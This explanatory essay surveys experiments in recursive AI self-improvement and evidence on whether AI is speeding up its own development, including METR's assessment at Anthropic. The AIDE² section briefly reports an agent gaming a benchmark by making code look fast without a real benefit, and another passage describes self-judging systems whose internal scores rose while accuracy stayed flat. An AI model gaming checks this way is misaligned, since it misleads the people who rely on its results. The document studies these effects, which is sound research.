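- To show that the final system is better than the first, test both on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes.
- To show that gains build up, run such a test after every round.
- To show that the process works reliably, repeat the whole run.
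- To show that the improver has got better, let the old and new improvers work on identical copies of one system with the same budget, and compare what they produce.
- To show that gains compound, repeat that comparison over many rounds and find a growing advantage.

A swap test compares an old improver with a new one. Both must start from identical copies of a system, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easily they are improved. Suppose that systems X and Y both score zero, but any improver would add 10 points to X and 80 to Y. If the old improver works on X and the new one on Y, the new one will look eight times better even though it is no better.

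Few studies meet this standard. Chen and colleagues examined 114, of which 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and 22% tested at least two complete reruns. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a system that was better at making improvements, but only four compared an earlier and a later version with the same starting points and equal budgets.

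Random error in test scores can also look like progress. Suppose a loop makes 99 useless proposals and accepts one whenever its noisy test score beats the best so far. If the errors are independent, the loop will accept about four proposals on average, and its recorded score will rise even though nothing has improved.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with a simple coding agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files, and let it change its own tools, instructions and working methods. One round goes as follows:

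1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and a further 140 on one benchmark if it is among the best.
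5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only a fifth of them but has no children gets almost the same weight. The search therefore keeps returning to neglected agents, in case a change that looks useless now turns out to be helpful later.

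After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from open-source software. Among other changes, the agent had learned to replace single passages in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The table compares the full system with versions that lack one of its parts.

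| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

With a fixed improver, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting the improver change therefore accounts for at most the other 11 points. This difference is probably real, since three full runs on Polyglot varied by only a few points. But the comparison does not directly test whether the changing improver became better than the fixed one, because the two soon had different agents to work on.

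The archive mattered at least as much, because self-modification often went wrong. Only 51% of the agents created in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, a skill that further self-improvement depends on. Two of the winning agent's ancestors also scored lower than their parents. Without an archive, all later modifications built on such setbacks.

The best score in the archive cannot fall. It kept rising in the full run, while with the fixed improver the gains came early and then tapered off. Zhang and colleagues report that progress continued, not that it accelerated, and leave open whether a longer run would have gone further.

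The underlying language model, the rule for choosing parents, the tests and the model that diagnosed failures all stayed fixed. Changing the underlying model could improve results as much as the whole search did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 32% of the full Polyglot set, more than the evolved agent solved with the model used in the search. The evolved agent scored only 1.3 points higher than the starting agent when both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The improvements carried over much better on SWE-bench, where the starting agent solved 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The system discovered some good engineering, along with changes that seem to have compensated for one model's weaknesses.

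### Stronger successors in 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of its descendants. This addresses a weakness of the original system, since an agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while it works on a task.

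Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is its assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for programming, because self-modification is programming, but learning to write better poetry would not make a system better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore puts the instructions and code for improving the agent into the same editable program as the agent itself.

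Researchers let this system practise on two tasks: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze its improver and gave it 50 attempts at a new task, creating agents that grade answers to mathematics olympiad problems. They measured how far the best resulting agent surpassed the starting one. The original improver produced no gain in the typical run, while the evolved one raised accuracy from 0 to 63%. Transferring only the improver gave 62 points, while transferring only the task-solving part gave 10.

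This is good evidence that the improver had learned something general. It had, for example, written software to track which changes worked and to store lessons from earlier attempts. But the starting agent scored zero because it didn't produce answers in the required format, so part of the large gain came from fixing a trivial fault. The advantage also nearly disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, systems with the earlier practice reached 64% and systems without it 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper says that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

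*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which a research agent that engineers had developed over two years rewrote a simpler one. Over eight days, it proposed 99 changes and accepted seven, which raised the simpler agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-designed agent scored 0.749.

Seven acceptances are not many more than the four that luck alone would produce on the assumptions above, and two further runs produced only two and four. The stronger evidence comes from four outside benchmarks, on which the final agent matched or beat the human-designed one. One of these was weather forecasting, which had no counterpart among the tasks used for selection. The agent also cheated less in a separate test, where the share of cases in which it made code look fast without a matching benefit in real use fell from 55%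 to 32%. These are real improvements, but they did not accelerate. The accepted rewrites were proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gaps between them did not steadily shrink.

The human-designed agent proposed all seven rewrites, so the improver was fixed throughout the main run. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, which compared the agent produced by rewrite 47 with the human-designed agent as improvers. Each worked on identical copies of the rewritten agent for 50 steps, in three separate runs. The average final grade was 0.780 with the rewritten agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Grades reached their final level after about 20 steps with the rewritten agent and about 40 with the human-designed one, but three runs each are too few to show that this difference was more than noise.

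*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result, from tests of a system called MetaRSI-v1 on programming, science and mathematics. Without help from a stronger model, the system can create training data, edit its scaffold, train its model's parameters, and revise the rules it uses to choose among these methods. In the first round, it raised the average score of a small open model from 40 to 51. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the improved version. Improving one further with the original rules added 4.9 points, while improving the other with the revised rules added 7.2.

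The improver had therefore become better at making improvements, at least in this setting, although the comparison doesn't count the resources used to revise it. But the gains shrank, and by the fifth round the revised improver added only 1.4 points and the original 0.7. The tests' maximum score can't fully explain this, because the better of the two paths ended at an average of about 66 out of 100.

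Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds on six leading models, whose parameters they could not change. Here the scores came close to the top of the scale, so the table also gives the share of remaining failures that each round removed.

| Round | Average score | Points gained | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 87.3 | 7.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 90.1 | 2.8 | 22% |
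| 3 | 91.3 | 1.2 | 12% |

The gains shrink on both measures, as in the series that Good's argument failed to rule out. Tan and colleagues explain this by describing a closed loop as an amplifier that can make better use of what a model already knows, while new knowledge has to come from outside, for instance from a document, an experiment or a person. This explanation fits their results but may understate what a closed loop can do, since a system that can check its own attempts can discover proofs and programs that were not in anyone's data.

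### Speeding up the training of models

The gains so far mostly came from better scaffolds. A self-improvement loop that includes training new models could go further, and Google DeepMind achieved a small part of such a loop with *AlphaEvolve* (2025). People give the system a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini language models propose changes to the program, the scorer tests them, and the models then build on the best versions.

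AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a piece of code that carries out a basic operation on a chip, which Google used in training Gemini. The new version was 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The tuning took days, where engineers would have needed months. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

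AlphaEvolve is an example of self-enhancement in the full sense, since it runs on Gemini models and helped to train Gemini models, but the effect is weak. If each new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of improvement takes months. People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, and this process did not improve AlphaEvolve's own search method.

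In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler system that anyone with a suitable graphics chip can run. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the model predicts text better, and then tries another. Karpathy ran it for about two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These 20 also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

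On the same assumptions as before, if every change had been useless, about six would still have been accepted by luck, so finding 20 that also worked on another model is impressive. At the 2.5-fold yearly progress in training GPT-2-level models, an 11% saving equals about six weeks of progress. But autoresearch does not improve its own agent, because the small model it improves is far too weak to take over the editing. The agent was therefore no better on the second day than on the first. The goal, the five-minute limit and the instructions also stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues accordingly class both AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as systems that improve their outputs, although AlphaEvolve's output did feed back into the models behind it.

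A developer could make autoresearch self-improving by using its discoveries to train the next coding agent. Training that agent would take months rather than five minutes, and some changes that help a small model might not help a very large one.

### When models learn from their own output

Training AI models on the output of earlier models can also make them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. Later models made more and more errors. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

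The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns some rare subject. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none about it. If the next model learns only from that sample, neither it nor its successors can recover the subject. Rare material disappears first, and later the output becomes narrow and repetitive. Imperfect learning also adds errors, which become part of the next model's training data. The process resembles Henrich's account of Tasmania, where a skill disappears because too few learners copy it well.

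Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the experiment relied on discarding all earlier data in every generation, which developers rarely do. They compared this approach with adding each generation's output to all earlier data.

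In a simple statistical model, they could calculate the difference exactly. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If data accumulate, the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²

times the first, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large with replacement but only about 1.6 times as large with accumulation. Their experiments with models of text, molecules and images gave the same broad result: performance got worse when data replaced one another and stayed roughly stable when they accumulated.

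This is a convincing reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a model that avoids collapse does not necessarily improve. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues objected in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent a model from benefiting from a larger training set. The disagreement is partly over the word "collapse", which Gerstgrasser and colleagues use for error that keeps growing and Dohmatob and colleagues use for error that stops shrinking.

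By 2026, the more important question was how to select the synthetic data. The original experiment trained on unfiltered model output, but developers now usually keep only answers that pass some check. In one of the MetaRSI-v1 comparisons, a model trained on its own selected output gained 3.9 points on average. Tan and colleagues trained every candidate on all the data accumulated so far, starting from the same original model, and set aside part of the data for abilities the model already had. Their method thus combines outside checks with the remedy that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed.

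The quality of the checks on a system's results limits how far it can improve itself. Chen and colleagues describe a system in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while their accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study, one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never managed the task. Neither system collapsed, but judged by internal scores alone, both would have appeared to improve steadily. Automatic checks guard against such false progress, but the danger remains where the only check is another model's opinion, and more original data would not remove it.

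### Developers who work with AI

Most AI development still involves people, so it matters whether AI tools make them faster. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

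Checking and correcting the AI's code took time, and the developers knew their large projects better than the models did. The trial was small and its developers were unusually experienced, so it did not show that AI slows programmers in general. Its more lasting lesson is that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect, as the developers' were. Surveys in which engineers estimate their own productivity, like the one behind the fourfold gain at Anthropic, therefore need outside confirmation.

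METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they did not want to work without AI, so the tasks that benefited most were missing from the data. Many developers also had several agents working at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer a good measure of their output.

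The two trials suggest that this step in the loop went from harmful to helpful within about a year, at least for the developers who took part in both. They do not show how much faster AI improves as a result, because AI research also depends on experiments and training runs.

### What a fixed base model leaves open

None of these experiments showed progress that sped up over several rounds. The revised improver in MetaRSI-v1 came closest, making larger improvements than the original from the same starting point, but its improvements also shrank over time.

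| Experiment | What the loop could change | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, tests, choice of parents | Rose over 80 rounds, no acceleration shown |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improver | Language model, tests, choice of parents | Early advantage, then similar scores |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Language models, tests, improver in the main run | Rose, test of the new improver inconclusive |
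| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, scaffold, some training, rules of the improver | Original model, tests, budget per round | Rose by less each round |
| AlphaEvolve | Code used to train Gemini | Search method, scoring programs | Training 1% faster |
| autoresearch | Training code of a small model | The agent that edits it, goal, time limit | Training 11% faster |
| Training on unselected output, old data discarded | The model's parameters | Training method | Degraded |
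| The same, old data kept | The model's parameters | Training method | Roughly stable |

Gains can be expected to shrink when the underlying model hardly changes. A better scaffold helps a model use its abilities, but there are only so many ways to arrange them. Ord expected improvements of this kind to run out quickly, and the results so far are consistent with his prediction. These results are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because those who predict one expect the models themselves to improve.

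A new base model can raise the limit on an agent's performance. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score rose from 50% to 59.5% without further self-modification. If each new model allows another series of scaffold improvements, performance follows a chain of S-curves, and an experiment that uses only one model covers only one of them.

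The runs were also short, so even if the gains had accelerated, the long-run outcome would still be unknown. MetaRSI-v1 received the same budget in every round, while a company whose models earned more money could spend more on the next round. The larger budget could keep the gains from shrinking, although part of the growth would then come from outside the AI system.

*From AGI to ASI* proposes looking for scaling laws of recursive improvement, which would predict from early results when improvement will level off and how high it will get. Finding such laws would require data from several generations of base models, because a curve fitted to one generation could show the limit of that model rather than of the whole process. In the most direct test, a swap test between generations, researchers would give an older and a newer model the same chips, data and time to each train a successor from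 scratch, then compare the two successors. At the scale of today's leading models, each comparison would take months and require two full training runs, and a single comparison would not show whether the advantage grows across generations.

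## Whether AI development is speeding itself up

Without a swap test between generations of leading models, the best evidence about real AI development is indirect. Researchers can measure how fast a company's models improve as those models take over more of its research. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that progress there had become about twice as fast. Several forecasters took this as a sign that an intelligence explosion is near, but progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if AI did double the pace, the pace may not increase any further.

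### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, which METR did not try out itself. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its AI, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

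The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

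The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case part of the doubling never happened, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison.

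The unreleased models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration altogether, because they do not fit the view that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view. Anthropic's records also include the date when most employees could start using each model. This date matters more for a feedback loop than the public release date, since a model can help build its successor before it is released.

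METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, so the 80% is METR's subjective estimate, though METR saw much more of the evidence than other outsiders can.

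Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is the information needed to calculate how much AI development is speeding itself up. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

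Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments is already holding research back, but it is weaker evidence about a shortage that would appear only once research was several times faster. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make large contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

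Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of acceleration is progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly due to AI. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the factor was still below 2. Using a private version of that document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said it was plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has now crossed the twofold threshold too.

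The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A factor of 2 may be a sensible trigger for a company's safety policy, but it has no special significance in the theory of feedback loops and is not the onset threshold.

### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

A feedback loop can double the speed of AI development whether it is below or above its onset threshold. Suppose outside inputs, such as new staff and chips, produce one unit of growth in each round of model development. AI then adds the previous round's growth multiplied by the strength of the loop.

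| Round | Growth, loop strength 0.5 | Growth, loop strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 6.1 |
| Long run | 2 | No limit |

A single measurement of about 2 could come from the weaker loop in its fourth round or from the stronger loop in its first. A company could tell the two apart by not adding any more staff or chips, though none is likely to try this. Growth would then halve with every round in the weaker loop, while in the stronger one it would keep rising by a tenth.

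If the speed-up at Anthropic has already levelled off, METR's figures imply a fairly weak loop. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier level, and these give strengths of about 0.2 and 0.5. All three strengths lie between Naam's low estimate and the one based on Anthropic's staff survey. But if the speed-up is still growing, the loop could be stronger than any of these estimates and might already be above 1.

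Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be helping researchers far more than a doubled pace suggests. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, they must advance three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
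2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute does not grow any faster, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range becomes four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she guesses that each researcher works about ten times as fast as without AI.

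In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but it is weak confirmation, because staff voted with emoji on Slack and METR's own trials had shown that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the newer code was no worse or wordier, he concluded that researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. Estimates ranging from 2 to 12 times are too far apart to establish how strong the feedback loop is.

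The third step of Cotra's argument matters most here because it means a doubled pace can fade. In Jones's equation, a one-time tenfold increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, but growth slows again as ideas become harder to find. Naam, a sceptic, similarly warns that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. Several years of doubled pace at Anthropic would be stronger evidence of a working feedback loop than one fast year.

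Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will fully automate AI research soon, which he now thinks much more likely. The other is that progress will keep accelerating once it does, even with a fixed stock of compute. On this he has changed his mind less, because it depends on three links:

- More capable AI has to supply more research labour. Davidson now considers this link much stronger than he did.
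- More labour has to raise total research effort. Progress roughly doubled although compute grew no faster than before, which rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which the slower input alone sets the pace. Compute could still hold research back later.
- More research effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson considers this link a little stronger than before, because some recent gains came from research becoming easier, especially in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from graded attempts at tasks.

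The first and third links are competing explanations for the same speed-up. If AI has not done much of the research, then research itself must have become more productive, which would also strengthen the loop. Overall, Davidson thinks it "still could go either way".

The links could be measured separately. Researchers would need to know how much research effort each additional AECI point adds, and whether later points add more than earlier ones. They would also need to know how algorithmic progress responds to labour when compute for experiments stays the same, and whether the generation time is getting shorter. METR saw some evidence of this kind that is not public.

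Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The compute figures would help a good deal if they separated compute for running AI systems that do research from compute for experiments, since estimates of how strongly AI development speeds itself up depend heavily on that division. The share of work that AI performs is easier to misread, because AI could do nine tenths of the tasks while the remaining tenth still limited how fast research progressed.

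Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for this purpose as models approach the maximum scores. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How progress can speed up without a loop

AI progress had already accelerated once, at a time when AI could not have contributed much to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity.

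Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early data and checking how well it predicted the models of the following six months, then adding one more observation and repeating the process. On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted poorly. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

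The acceleration was therefore real, but it looks more like the result of a change of method than of AI increasingly speeding up its own development. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year until, at the start of the third year, developers switch to a new kind of model that brings an immediate gain of 5 points and then improves by 25 points a year. The yearly gains are 10, 10, 30, 25 and 25. In the third year, someone could fit an upward-bending curve to the data and forecast much larger gains, even though each kind of model improves at a constant rate. Epoch AI found that several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so its data did not rule them out.

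A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. The tests allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for those conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Still, the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may have sped up mainly in the fields where reinforcement learning is easiest.

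Reinforcement learning could also explain a temporary acceleration. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests that developers are scaling up methods that are very expensive to expand but started from a very low level. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and that this amount grows tenfold every year while total training compute grows threefold. Over three years, its share rises to 3%, 11% and then 37%. It cannot grow tenfold again in the fourth year, because that would take more compute than the company has. From then on it can grow only about as fast as the total, so progress slows again even without a setback.

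On this basis, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending. They had grown threefold a year before 2024. Popst adds that the acceleration on Epoch's index began at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. If so, self-enhancement cannot have caused the acceleration.

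METR's findings at Anthropic are harder to explain in this way. The switch to reasoning models happened within METR's baseline period, so the baseline for the later doubling already included at least part of its effect. A further expansion of reinforcement learning could still have contributed to the speed-up. Faster growth in total training compute did not cause it, but a company can shift compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. METR had figures for both stages, which presumably informed its judgement, but it published no separate estimates of how much each had accelerated. The slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* had not appeared in Anthropic's index by October 2026.

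Growth in total revenue can also speed up without a feedback loop, as faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Each company's growth rate stays the same, and the combined rate will level off once the faster company accounts for nearly all the revenue.

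### What AI has discovered

Discoveries are a useful check on benchmark scores because developers can't train their models on answers that nobody knows yet. In August 2026, METR staff compiled *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which uses public records from several fields to look for changes in the pace of discovery.

| Record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
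| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year | No acceleration |

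The discovery of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. In cURL and OpenSSL, people credited AI with most of the additional discoveries. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft flaws were credited to AI, so the rise there could reflect unacknowledged AI use or more people looking for flaws. The increase was smaller among severe flaws and smaller still among those that attackers had exploited, so some of the additional discoveries were evidently minor.

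The staff found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but they had trouble measuring it. A doubling of combinatorics papers does not mean that knowledge has doubled, and well-known lists of open problems are too short to show reliable trends. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved just under two of Ben Green's hundred open problems a year. The staff counted three more results after December 2025, two of them with AI, though one settled only half of a problem. In 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude settled one of Stephen Smale's eighteen problems by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

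The third group of records is the most relevant to self-enhancement, because a software loop has to produce better algorithms. The staff examined seven series on optimisation, including file compression, chess, matrix multiplication and the training of small neural networks, and none showed a clear acceleration. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, people credited AI with five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the progress. But records began to fall regularly in September 2025 after eight quiet months, and unacknowledged AI use may be part of the reason.

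This seems to conflict with the doubled pace at Anthropic, which compute growth did not explain. Secrecy may account for the difference, since AI companies have good reason to keep algorithms to themselves, and Anthropic limits how much its public models can help others develop leading AI. Funding may also matter, since people have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities with AI, while chess programs and compression attract much smaller budgets. AI may also be better suited to some searches than to others. If secrecy is the main reason, public records will become a worse guide to the feedback loop as it strengthens.

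Naam concluded in September 2026 that AI progress showed no signs of acceleration, though he said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. His conclusion about the pace was already doubtful, because Epoch AI had found an acceleration on three of its four measures in April. METR's data from inside Anthropic, which came six weeks after Naam's conclusion, weakened it further. But he was mainly arguing against a runaway loop, and nothing since has shown one, although the question remains unsettled. An increase from one steady pace to another about twice as fast is consistent with a loop below its onset threshold.

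### Better algorithms and the need for compute

A feedback loop that runs on software alone can speed up AI progress only to the extent that the progress comes from better software. If larger training runs had produced most of the recent gains, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could do little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders usually overestimated the number.

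This makes a software loop more plausible in two ways. First, algorithmic progress doesn't have to speed up as much to double overall progress. If algorithms supply four fifths of overall progress and compute growth supplies the rest, algorithms must advance 2.25 times as fast, compared with three times as fast when each supplies half. By Cotra's second step, the labour needed then falls from nine times to about five times. Second, it weakens the worry that new algorithms are worth little without ever larger training runs, though training compute can have grown a lot while staying below 10^26 operations.

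But past algorithmic progress also depended on Anthropic's researchers having more colleagues and more chips for experiments every year, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The statement therefore shifts attention from the compute used to train the final model to the compute used to test ideas. It does not show whether r is above 1, because that depends on how much research the algorithms required as well as how much they achieved.

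Kaplan's article also offers a way to test whether reinforcement learning explains the acceleration. It includes Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Loss therefore misses everything that models learn later, which Kaplan regards as a drawback if companies use it to set limits on AI, but which helps to separate the causes here. If benchmark scores began improving faster but loss did not, the change probably came from the later stage of training. If both began improving faster, a broader improvement in research would be more likely.

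### Forecasts of the loop

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

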